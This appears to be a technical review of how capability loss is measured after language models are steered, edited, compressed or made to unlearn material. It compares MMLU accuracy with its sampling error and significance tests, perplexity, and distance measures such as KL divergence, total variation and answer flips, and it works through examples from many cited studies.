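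Without steering, the model scored 82.2% on MMLU. At the strengths that Herbster and colleagues selected, the results were:

| Method | Honesty score (24 before steering) | MMLU points lost | Compassion score (25 before steering) | MMLU points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 62 | 3 | 71 | 0 |
| Target | 77 | 16 | 75 | 4 |
| Uniform | 75 | 13 | 78 | 7 |

Herbster and colleagues conclude that the mirror method preserves capability best. It had the smallest losses, but it also changed the behaviour least. For both behaviours, the methods that lost more MMLU points also scored higher on the behaviour, so all three are on the frontier. The table alone doesn't show which method would lose the fewest MMLU points at the same level of honesty.

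The 16-point loss on Llama may have occurred because the target method pushed tokens that needed no correction. Llama's activations for ordinary text, including MMLU questions, fall near the honesty boundary or on its wrong side. On Qwen3.6-27B, the same method stayed within about 0.6 points of the original score for honesty.

Herbster and colleagues also ran MT-Bench, in which a judge rates answers to 80 conversational questions from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the steered model's answers with the unsteered model's. They found that MMLU was the most sensitive of the three to steering, but the benchmarks use different scales and the order may not hold for other behaviours. When they steered against toxicity, uniform steering at strength 1 cut the AlpacaEval win rate to 0.37, where 0.5 means no loss, and steering at strength 4 cut it to 0.01.

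### Why the losses differ so much

| Study | Strength of steering | Largest MMLU loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sprejer and colleagues | The tool's default | 17.8 (average over 14 behaviours) |
| Herbster and colleagues | Strongest effect with coherence at 90% or more of the baseline | 16.4 (selective methods, Llama) |
| Li, Fastowski and colleagues | 1.5 times the steering vector | 8.5 |
| *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* | Up to 20% of the activation's usual size | 2.25 (whole vectors) |

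Differences in strength are an obvious possible explanation for the differing results. *Tracing Moral Foundations* set its limit at 20% partly because MMLU scores held up to that point, so the small losses within that range partly reflect that choice. At 40%, one model lost 5.2 points. Sprejer and colleagues tested only one strength and acknowledge that a weaker setting might have preserved more accuracy. No two of these studies produced the same amount of behavioural change, so their results could lie at different points on similar curves.

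Scoring probably matters as well. Sprejer and colleagues had the models reason in writing before answering, which gave the steering many tokens to disrupt, and they marked responses without a proper answer tag as wrong. Missing tags were strongly associated with incoherent text. Responses with the lowest coherence rating were correct only 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for those with the highest. Some of the 17.8 points therefore come from models failing to finish an answer, which the letter scoring in *Tracing Moral Foundations* could not have recorded.

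Herbster and colleagues' results on a single model and test show that the method matters too. But the four studies differ in method, strength, models and scoring, so we cannot tell from the table how much each contributed. Running one steered model at several strengths and scoring it both ways would at least separate the effects of strength and scoring.

### Sampling error

A score also depends on which questions are in the test. Miller treats them as a random draw from a much larger population of questions, and the standard error measures how much the score would typically vary between draws.

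Each answer counts as 1 or 0. If the probability of a correct answer is *p*, the variance of one answer is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent answers divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At 70% accuracy, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.21, so the standard error is 0.4 percentage points on the full test, 1.2 on 1,500 questions and 2.3 on 400. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so a score of 70% on 400 questions is compatible with true values from about 65.5% to 74.5%.

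If a study tests the original and the steered model on two separate sets of 1,500 questions, the variances of the two scores add, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.2, or about 1.7 points. The study would often miss a true loss of 2 points.

### Comparing the same questions before and after

Using the same questions for both models is much more precise, because a question that is hard for the original model is usually hard for the steered one too. Only the questions whose result changed contribute to the difference. Let *b* be the number that went from right to wrong and *c* the number that went from wrong to right. The loss is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

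SE = √(((*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²)/*n*)

The squared term is usually tiny. If 5% of 1,500 answers changed between right and wrong, the standard error is close to √(0.05/1,500), which is about 0.6 points. That is roughly a third of the error with separate sets of questions. (A change from one wrong answer to another doesn't count here.)

The precision depends on how many answers change. If 20% of them change, the standard error doubles, even if the gains and losses cancel out. Readers can't calculate this error from the two accuracies alone, so studies should also report *b* and *c*.

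Miller also gives a formula for the smallest loss that a test is likely to detect. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real loss, it comes to about 2.8 standard errors. For tests of the sizes mentioned so far, that gives:

| Questions | Error of one score at 70% | Detectable loss if 5% of answers change | Detectable loss if 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
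| 400 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 570 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 1,500 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 14,042 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Sprejer and colleagues used 171 questions, which was enough to establish an average fall of 17.8 points but not a fall for every individual behaviour. Llama-8B scored 60.8% when steered to be "concise", about 3 points below the average without steering. If 10% of the answers changed, the standard error would be 2.4 points, so the result is compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of nearly 8 points.

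Their study also shows how the number of responses can overstate a score's precision. Each method produced 2,394 responses per model, but these were answers to the same 171 questions under 14 behaviours. Treating all the responses as independent gives a standard error of about 1 point for a score of 64%, while treating the 171 questions as the whole sample gives 3.7 points. The right value lies between the two, depending on how similar the results for one question are across behaviours. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for related answers. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

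Mistakes of this kind may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The correct standard errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

When a model generates answers, random token sampling adds another source of variation, because some answers will change even without an intervention. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a null test for this, which compares two samples from the same unmodified model. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this variation. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness, but Miller advises against changing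 the sampling temperature for this purpose because it changes the behaviour of the model under test.

### McNemar's test and "no significant drop"

McNemar's test checks whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. It uses only the questions whose result changed. If the intervention had no overall effect on accuracy, each changed question would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

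Suppose 75 of 1,500 results change. If 50 are losses and 25 are gains, accuracy has fallen by 1.7 points. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time, so the drop is statistically significant by the usual 5% standard. If 45 are losses and 30 are gains, accuracy has fallen by 1 point. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so this drop is not significant.

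The best estimate in the second result is a loss of 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 0.1. Many papers would report this as "no significant drop" and conclude that the intervention preserved capability, but the interval includes a loss of 2 points as well as zero.

A smaller test makes the problem worse. At the same rates of change, a 400-question test would show 12 losses and 8 gains. The estimated loss is still 1 point, but the interval extends to a loss of 3.2 points, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. If "no significant drop" is the standard for safety, a researcher can meet it more easily by asking fewer questions.

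A confidence bound reverses this incentive. The researcher sets a capability budget in advance and calculates the largest accuracy loss, relative to the original model, that is plausible given the data. The setting passes only if that loss is within the budget. In the example with 45 losses and 30 gains, the one-sided 95% bound is a loss of 1.95 points, so the setting passes with a budget of 3 points and fails with a budget of 1. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses a two-sided version, an equivalence test, in which the change must lie between two limits set in advance.

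Showing that a loss is within a limit takes many questions when the allowed loss is small. Suppose an intervention causes no overall loss but changes 5% of the results, half for the better and half for the worse. To have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 1 point, a study needs about 3,100 questions. If 20% of the results change, it needs about 12,400, which is most of MMLU. A harmless setting can therefore fail because the test was too small. This may partly explain why Raj's one-point limit, which also used the pessimistic end of the interval, so often ruled out every setting except no steering.

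A cost curve involves many comparisons. With 20 harmless settings and a 5% false-alarm rate, about one will show a significant change by luck. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, corrects for this across all the comparisons in a study. The correction is appropriate when the researcher wants to claim that a drop is real. But it also makes each drop harder to detect, so a study that accepts every setting without a significant drop will accept larger drops as it tests more settings. Confidence bounds also need a correction, because the setting that looks best among twenty has probably been lucky with its questions too. Researchers should therefore confirm that setting on questions that weren't used to choose it.

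## Perplexity as a measure of lost capability

Many of MMLU's problems come from having only a few hundred or a few thousand right-or-wrong answers. Perplexity avoids these problems by measuring how well a model predicts every token of an ordinary text. Model-editing researchers have used it to detect models that a single edit has ruined. It works well for that, but it is much less reliable for the losses of a few points that most capability budgets are about.

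### The formula

Take a text of *N* tokens, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability the model gives to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. Perplexity, as *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it, is

PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

The part in brackets is the average loss per token. Here is the calculation for a four-token text with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Loss |
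|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| cat | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| sat | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| down | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The average loss is 1.15, so the perplexity is *e* to the power of 1.15, or about 3.16. A model that spread its probability evenly over 3.16 tokens at every step would have the same perplexity, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends comparing models that split text differently by bits-per-byte, which averages the loss over bytes instead of tokens. Interventions normally don't change how the model splits text, so researchers can divide the changed model's perplexity by the original's. A ratio of 1.15 means the average loss rose by 0.14 nats per token.

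### Why researchers use it

Perplexity needs no questions, answer key or judge. One pass over a 2,000-token passage gives 2,000 measurements, whereas a multiple-choice question gives one. (Neighbouring tokens are related, so they are worth fewer than 2,000 independent answers.)

Perplexity is also continuous. If the probability of the correct token fell from 0.99 to 0.60, a change that MMLU accuracy misses, the loss on that token would rise from 0.01 to 0.51. Perplexity can keep getting worse past the level of random guessing. A model that guessed evenly among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257, and a confidently wrong model can have a far higher one.

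### How one edit can ruin a model

The case for perplexity in editing research began when Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) showed, in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, that a single edit with the fact-editing method ROME can leave a model unable to write coherent text. Benchmarking a model after every edit would have taken too long, so they looked for a faster warning sign. They applied edits from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, to fresh copies of GPT-J and measured each copy's perplexity on 50 sentences. A few copies had extremely high perplexity, and the 30 with the highest scored far below the original model on three benchmarks.

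They then assembled a larger dataset, ME-PPL, of 10,000 English sentences averaging 23 words. Three quarters come from two collections of web text, and the rest from books, news, Wikipedia and other sources. To test whether perplexity tracks task scores, they edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2 7B to produce 23 versions of each, with perplexities ranging from the original level to about 50,000. Higher perplexity accompanied lower scores on every benchmark (six for Llama-2, three for the others), and every rank correlation was statistically significant.

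With a perplexity of 1,000 as the threshold for collapse, single ROME edits from CounterFact destroyed GPT-2 XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama-2 in 21. The worst case for each model looked like this, with accuracy in percent:

| Model | Perplexity | PIQA (chance 50) | HellaSwag (chance 25) | LAMBADA (chance 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8 → 52.7 | 40.0 → 25.7 | 44.6 → 0.0 |
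| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4 → 51.9 | 49.5 → 26.2 | 61.4 → 0.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5 → 50.9 | 57.1 → 26.1 | 68.1 → 0.1 |

The usual check on an edit is whether answers to unrelated questions have changed, and it could miss a collapse in the model's general capability. One edited GPT-2 XL passed this check even though its perplexity was 6,275 and its score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, was close to chance.

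Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the collapses to an inconsistency in ROME's code. The method changes a weight matrix **W** by

Δ = (**v** − **Wk**) **k**ᵀ**C**⁻¹ / (**k**ᵀ**C**⁻¹**k**)

where **k** is the key for the subject, **v** is the new value, and **C** summarizes the keys of ordinary text. The key should be an average over several versions of the prompt with random text added. The code used this average in some places and the key of the bare prompt in others, including one of the two keys in the denominator. If the two keys differ greatly, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the weight change enormous. Gupta and colleagues' repaired version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, r-ROME had the model preferring the new fact in 97.9% of cases, compared with 62.4% for the original code.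 The sudden collapses disappeared, though the model still got gradually worse as edits accumulated.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, reproduced the collapse on GPT-2 XL with facts that the earlier studies had not used. Their tool reports perplexity on the 50-sentence version of ME-PPL. Perplexity was nearly unchanged after an edit that put Sri Lanka south of Australia, and it stayed in the normal range after one that made Paris the capital of Germany. An edit that put China in Antarctica raised perplexity about fifty-fold. The subject in that prompt is a single token at the beginning, a pattern that earlier work had linked to collapse. When the same edit was made with r-ROME, perplexity stayed in the normal range.

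Three edits to one old model are too few to generalize from, but they agree with the much larger 2024 experiment that perplexity exposes a collapsed model. They are weaker evidence that ordinary edits are harmless. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that ROME edits raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5 on average for GPT-2 XL, but only from 9.46 to 9.59 for Llama-3.2 3B.

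### Losses short of collapse

The 2024 correlations provide little evidence about small losses, because the edited models ranged from intact to useless. Any measure that separates those extremes will correlate with task scores. Yang, Sun and colleagues recommend perplexity for spotting drastic changes but not for precise comparisons.

The paper's own results show that a model can lose much of its capability while its perplexity stays below a threshold of 1,000. In one test, Llama-2 received 107 successive edits with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that changes several layers, using facts that had not caused collapse before. Perplexity rose from 37 to 100, a tenth of the threshold. But the score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%, and accuracy on four MMLU subjects fell from 36.9% to 28.3%, not far above chance. The paper describes both ROME and MEMIT as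 preserving the model's capabilities on these facts, which is fair for ROME but hard to accept for MEMIT.

A lower threshold would not solve the problem, because models with the same perplexity can have very different task scores. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B with several methods and also added random noise to the weights. AlphaEdit, shown in the table, is an editing method designed to protect unrelated knowledge.

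| Change to the model | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.80 | 62.75 |
| MEMIT | 11.49 | 60.50 |
| Random noise, strongest setting | 25.97 | 37.25 |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 28.96 | 62.75 |
| AlphaEdit | 30.70 | 27.50 |
| LoRA, aggressive settings | 39.23 | 61.00 |

At a perplexity of about 30, one model kept its original MMLU score and another scored close to chance. The model with the highest perplexity lost less than 2 points.

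The cautious LoRA result may not have been a false alarm. All the MMLU scores are multiples of a quarter of a point, as they would be with 400 questions, and a test of that size can miss a 3-point loss. On a task MMLU doesn't cover, in which Anand gave the model retrieved documents that contradicted one another, its accuracy was 47.1%, compared with 59.2% for the original model. MEMIT did slightly worse on this task, at 45.4%, even though its perplexity was only 17% above the original model's. Perplexity was therefore a useful sign of the damage to the LoRA model, but it gave little indication of the damage done by MEMIT.

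Perplexity tracks capability closely among models trained from scratch on the same data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that such models have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity, even when their sizes, architectures and training settings differ. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on this result in *Small-Scale Experiments*. A model no longer meets that training condition after an intervention, which changes the finished model using a steering vector, a computed edit or new training data. Anand's table shows how badly perplexity can then fail to track capability.

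### Which text the model has to predict

Perplexity depends on the text used to measure it. The unmodified GPT-2 XL scores 68 on ME-PPL and 17.8 on Holmov and colleagues' sample of Wikipedia, probably in large part because ME-PPL consists of single sentences with little context. More importantly, perplexity on a text can only reveal damage to abilities that help predict that text.

Model compression provides a clean example, since it also changes a finished model and can damage it. Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, compressed Llama-3.1-8B with six methods and tested it on financial tasks. Four of the methods store the weights at lower precision:

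| Method | Wikipedia perplexity (7.22 before) | Points lost, classification | Points lost, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

Perplexity ranks all six methods correctly by capability loss on classification. On numerical questions it misplaces GPTQ, which has a better perplexity than AWQ but three times the capability loss. The two methods that delete weights have the highest perplexities and the largest losses on both kinds of task, so the rank correlation for numerical questions is still 0.83. Perplexity was a decent way to identify the methods that did severe damage, but it was poor for choosing between two mild ones.

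GPTQ may also have had an advantage on this test, because it adjusted the weights using Wikipedia text. The same could happen with an intervention whose designer uses a sample of general text to limit side effects. If the perplexity test uses similar text, it measures damage on the kind of text the designer most tried to protect.

Perplexity is more informative when it is measured on text that matches the suspected damage. *PreUnlearn* (2026) studied unlearning, which trains a model to forget chosen material, and tested three groups of Wikipedia passages that the training might have affected by accident. Accuracy on questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points, and the groups ranked in the same order by perplexity ratio. This result comes from one model and one unlearning method, but it suggests measuring perplexity on several kinds of text and reporting each separately.

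*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) describes steering models to judge arguments by logical form instead of by whether the conclusion sounds true. At the chosen strengths, perplexity on multilingual web text rose by at most 5%, which the paper presents as evidence that the method is safe. But in its exam results, accuracy fell more on factual subjects than on reasoning subjects as steering grew stronger.

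### A few very bad predictions

The loss on a token has no upper limit, so a few tokens can dominate the average. In the four-token text, suppose an edit lowers the probability of "sat" from 0.1 to 0.00001 and leaves the other three probabilities unchanged. Perplexity rises from 3.16 to 31.6.

Perplexity rises by 20% if 2% of the tokens in a text become ten thousand times less likely, or if every token becomes 17% less likely. In the first case the model may have lost a specific body of knowledge, while in the second it may only have become a little less sure of everything. Averaging the perplexities of separate sentences, instead of averaging their losses first, gives even more weight to the sentences the model predicts worst. For two equally long sentences with perplexities of 10 and 1,000, averaging the perplexities gives 505, while averaging the losses first gives a perplexity of 100.

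Extreme perplexity values are also less informative than they seem. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), one method multiplied the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B by more than 10⁵³. Once a model predicts worse than uniform guessing over its vocabulary, further increases in perplexity mostly reflect how confident it is in the wrong tokens.

Conversely, a mistake can make the whole output wrong while barely raising perplexity. Suppose a model has to copy 1,000 binary digits. It gives the correct digit a probability of 0.999 in 999 places and 0.001 in the remaining one. Its perplexity is 1.008, close to the ideal value of 1, but the copy is wrong. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved that this problem affects a wide class of language models. If such a model copies some sufficiently long sequence correctly and confidently,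 there is another sequence that it copies incorrectly with almost the same perplexity.

Looking at individual tokens helps with both problems. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of sentences and checks whether the difference in perplexity comes from the words that should cause it. A study of an intervention could similarly list the tokens whose loss rose most.

### Changes in confidence and style

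Perplexity combines how often a model is right with how sure it is. Veličković and colleagues separate the two with a simple model of two-option questions. The model is right on a share *a* of the questions and always gives its chosen answer the same probability *c*. Its average loss is

−*a* log *c* − (1 − *a*) log(1 − *c*)

Suppose an original model and two altered versions have these values:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Average loss | Perplexity |
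|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 0.60 | 0.592 | 1.81 |
| Version A | 75% | 0.75 | 0.562 | 1.75 |
| Version B | 85% | 0.99 | 0.699 | 2.01 |

Version A gets more answers wrong than the original but has a better perplexity, because the original was less confident than its accuracy justified. Version B gets more answers right but has a worse perplexity, because its rare mistakes raise perplexity a lot. On a cost curve with perplexity as the capability axis, version A would appear to have gained capability and version B to have lost it.

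Veličković and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a real network trained to tell whether a binary string contains an odd number of ones. They compared versions of the network saved at different points in training. On strings as short as those in training, versions with lower loss almost always scored higher (a correlation of −0.94). On 128-digit strings, far longer than any in training, the correlation was positive, and the highest-scoring version had one of the worst perplexities. Strong steering may also put a model in conditions unlike those it was trained on.

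A change in style can raise the loss in the same way. Fine-tuning a chatbot to use British spelling lowers the probability it gives to "color" in American text. If one token in a hundred becomes ten times less likely for this reason, perplexity rises by 2.3% without any loss of ability. In another run from *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, unlearning raised perplexity without changing the rank of any correct answer. The paper therefore uses perplexity as a warning that the model has changed and classifies methods based on the answers.

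### Perplexity of the model's own writing

The perplexity discussed so far measures how well the altered model predicts a fixed text. In many steering studies, the altered model instead generates the text, and a separate, unmodified model computes the text's perplexity. This measures how predictable the output is to the unmodified model.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared perplexity with a judge's fluency ratings across 48 combinations of model and intervention and found a rank correlation of zero. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a steered model that wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over had low perplexity. Fine-tuned models sometimes wrote ornate, fluent sentences that had high perplexity. The share of distinct words in the text had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency and is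 easy to compute, although it might not detect problems subtler than repetition.

Perplexity on a fixed text can also miss failures that appear when a model generates its own text. The fixed text supplies the correct previous words at every step, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. A model that gets stuck repeating itself when it writes can still be good at predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article.

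### A 15% budget

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) uses perplexity as the capability axis of a cost curve. It plots the share of non-sexist answers against the original model's perplexity divided by the altered model's, and it accepts settings that raise perplexity by up to 15%. Within that limit, the paper's editing method reached 82.5% non-sexist answers on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 12.5% for steering.

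Two of the compressed models in Ye and colleagues' study would have met a budget of a 15% rise in perplexity, although both lost more than 5 points on numerical questions. GPTQ raised perplexity by 4% and RTN by 10%. Anand's MEMIT model lost only about 2 points on MMLU but would have exceeded the budget, with a rise of 17%. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but it shows that a perplexity budget does not correspond to a fixed number of lost answers.

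The ranking of editing above steering also assumes that equal perplexity means equal damage for both methods. Anand's random noise and cautious LoRA had similar perplexities but MMLU scores 25 points apart, so task scores at the chosen settings are needed to check this assumption. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports both measures for its own editing method. Wikipedia perplexity rose from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000, and scores on six tasks, including coding and science, stayed stable. A study that tests many strengths can save time by measuring perplexity at every setting, discarding settings where the model has collapsed, and running the task tests only on the rest.

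## Distance from the original model: KL divergence, total variation and changed answers

Accuracy and perplexity measure how good a model is, while distance measures how much the changed model differs from the original. Gains and losses that cancel out in a score both add to the distance. Distance measures need no answer key because they compare the changed model only with the original. For the same reason, they don't show whether a change is an improvement or damage.

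### Three measures on one prediction

Suppose a model has read "The cat slept on the" and can continue with only three tokens. An intervention changes their probabilities from *p* to *q*:

| Token | Before (*p*) | After (*q*) | *p* log(*p*/*q*) | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.087 | 0.08 |
| sofa | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.047 | 0.05 |
| roof | 0.10 | 0.13 | −0.026 | 0.03 |

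KL divergence is the sum of the fourth column:

KL = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*) = 0.014 nats

It equals the average extra loss per token when the changed model predicts text that the original wrote.

Total variation is half the sum of the last column:

TV = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*| = 0.08

So 8% of the probability has moved to other tokens. The sum counts this 8% twice, once for the tokens that lost it and once for the tokens that gained it. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) reports 1 − TV as the "expected acceptance rate". This is the highest rate at which the two models' sampled tokens could match, here 92%.

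A flip is a change in the top-ranked token. "Sofa" has overtaken "mat", so this position has a flip. To compare the models on a whole text, researchers run both on it and average KL and total variation over the positions. The flip rate is the share of positions with a flip.

KL can rise sharply while the other two measures barely change. Suppose the intervention had instead cut "roof" from 0.10 to one in ten million and given the difference to "mat". Total variation would be 0.10, close to its earlier value, and "mat" would still rank first. KL would be 1.29, about 90 times its earlier value. KL has no upper limit because log(*p*/*q*) grows without limit as *q* approaches zero, whereas total variation cannot exceed 1.

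KL also depends on which model comes first in the formula. The version above, forward KL, weights each token by the original model's probability. Reverse KL swaps *p* and *q*. Both are 0.014 for the change in the table, but when the probability of "roof" falls almost to zero, reverse KL is only 0.11. Forward KL is more sensitive when a token the original model used becomes very unlikely in the changed model.

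### Equal accuracy, different answers

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared models with compressed copies that stored their numbers at lower precision. Across six compression schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original's, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the notation used for McNemar's test, where *b* of *n* answers go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, the loss of accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and the flip rate is (*b* + *c*)/*n*. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the flip rate on MMLU by 43%.

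The gains and losses nearly balance, even though a right answer can go wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one, because the models were less confident in their wrong answers. On MMLU, the largest Llama-2 model's first choice was 0.76 ahead of its second when the model was right, but only 0.43 ahead when it was wrong. One form of 4-bit compression changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. On 1,000 questions of which the original gets 600 right, compression would change 30 right answers and 53 wrong ones. If half of the 53 become correct, the model loses 30 right answers and gains 26. Accuracy then falls by only 0.4 points, although 5.6% of the answers have switched between right and wrong.

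Dutta and colleagues found the same weakness in perplexity. One token becoming more probable can offset another becoming less probable, so noise that raises and lowers log-probabilities equally can leave perplexity unchanged. KL is never negative at any position, so changes at different positions can't cancel out. On MMLU, KL's rank correlation with flips was 0.981.

The compressed models with many flips also did worse in MT-Bench conversations, so they had a loss in quality that people could notice even though their benchmark accuracy was stable.

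However, a distance measured over tokens can differ greatly from one measured over answers. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, compressed a 7-billion-parameter model to 4 bits and tested it on PIQA. Accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.7% and 4.84% of the answers flipped, but total variation was 0.56. They measured total variation over the entire vocabulary at the first token after the prompt, but chose each answer by comparing the full likelihoods of the two options. Much of the probability that moved may have gone to tokens that don't affect which option is chosen. They also prove that grouping tokens into answers can reduce total variation but never increase it.

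### How many decisions a given distance changes

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how distance from the original model relates to changes in the top-ranked token. The study compared 802 altered copies of 19 open models with their originals on five collections of text. The nine types of alteration included rounding the weights, deleting some of them, removing whole layers and adding random noise. At every position, the original and the altered copy were given the same preceding text.

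The median number of flips per unit of total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies were between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.04 therefore means that about 4% of the top-ranked tokens have changed, whatever the model, text or kind of alteration.

The conversion from KL to flips, by contrast, depends on the model and text. For a given model and text, the share of flipped tokens grew roughly with the square root of KL, and all nine families followed nearly the same curve. But the multiplier ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts, so a KL of 0.01 could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens had flipped.

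Most of this variation arises from averaging KL over a text before taking the square root. Two texts of 100 tokens can both have an average KL of 0.01, even if every token in the first has a KL of 0.01 while one token in the second has a KL of 1 and the rest have none. If the expected flips at each token are proportional to the square root of its KL, the first text has 100 × 0.1 = 10 units of expected flips and the second has 1. The second text is an extreme version of a worked math solution, in which the model is nearly certain of most tokens and unsure of only a few. In Felicio's data, a given KL did correspond to fewer flips on math problems than on ordinary prose.

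This matters when someone compares numbers from two reports. Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with more flips had the smaller distance:

| Pairs compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

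So within one study that uses one model and one text, KL orders the settings about as well as total variation does, but it is unreliable for comparing cost curves from different papers.

The ratio also held up in tests whose criteria Felicio registered in advance. On Python code, which the main study did not use, it was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tested, while three of the predictions about KL each failed for at least half of the models. For three new models, the ratio mostly stayed in its earlier range, but it fell to 0.91 on code for one of them.

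### Where the square root comes from

Suppose an intervention changes each token's logit by ε*u*, where *u* is the pattern of the change and ε is its size. Softmax then gives the new probabilities

*q* = *p* exp(ε*u*) / Σ *p* exp(ε*u*)

Putting this into the formula for KL leaves

KL = log(Σ *p* exp(ε*u*)) − ε Σ *pu*

When ε is small, the logarithm is approximately ε Σ *pu* + ½ε² Var(*u*), where Var(*u*) is the variance of *u* under the original probabilities. The terms in ε cancel, so

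KL ≈ ½ε² Var(*u*)

The first-order terms in KL must cancel. KL is zero when nothing changes and can't be negative, so it has a minimum at the original model, where its slope is zero. The gap between the top two logits has no such minimum and changes in direct proportion to ε.

The sleeping cat shows the difference. Starting from the original probabilities, lower the logit of "mat" by ε and raise that of "sofa" by ε:

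| ε | Lead of "mat" over "sofa" (logits) | Total variation | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.023 | 0.0011 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.0045 |
| 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.090 | 0.0179 |

Each doubling of ε doubles total variation and quadruples KL. At this position, the top token changes at some ε between 0.10 and 0.20. In a long text, the top token's lead over the runner-up varies widely between positions, and the number of leads small enough for the shift to overturn grows in proportion to ε. Since KL grows with ε², the number of changed tokens is proportional to the square root of KL.

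The argument doesn't depend on what moved the logits, so it applies to weak steering as well as to compression. If behaviour and flips both grow in proportion to steering strength, a cost curve with KL on its capability axis starts flat and bends upward. The first half of the behavioural gain comes with only a quarter of the final KL, but half of the final total variation. A reader could mistake the flat start for a safe region at low strength.

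Very small KL values are also sensitive to rounding in the computation. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested this on compressed copies of a small Qwen model. For the two 8-bit copies, which were closest to the original, converting the logits to a coarser number format before computing KL caused errors of 31–124% in the reported value, and one half-precision routine returned zero for both. For the 3-bit and 4-bit copies, whose KL was much larger, errors in the calculation itself were at most 0.1% for every method that returned a finite number.

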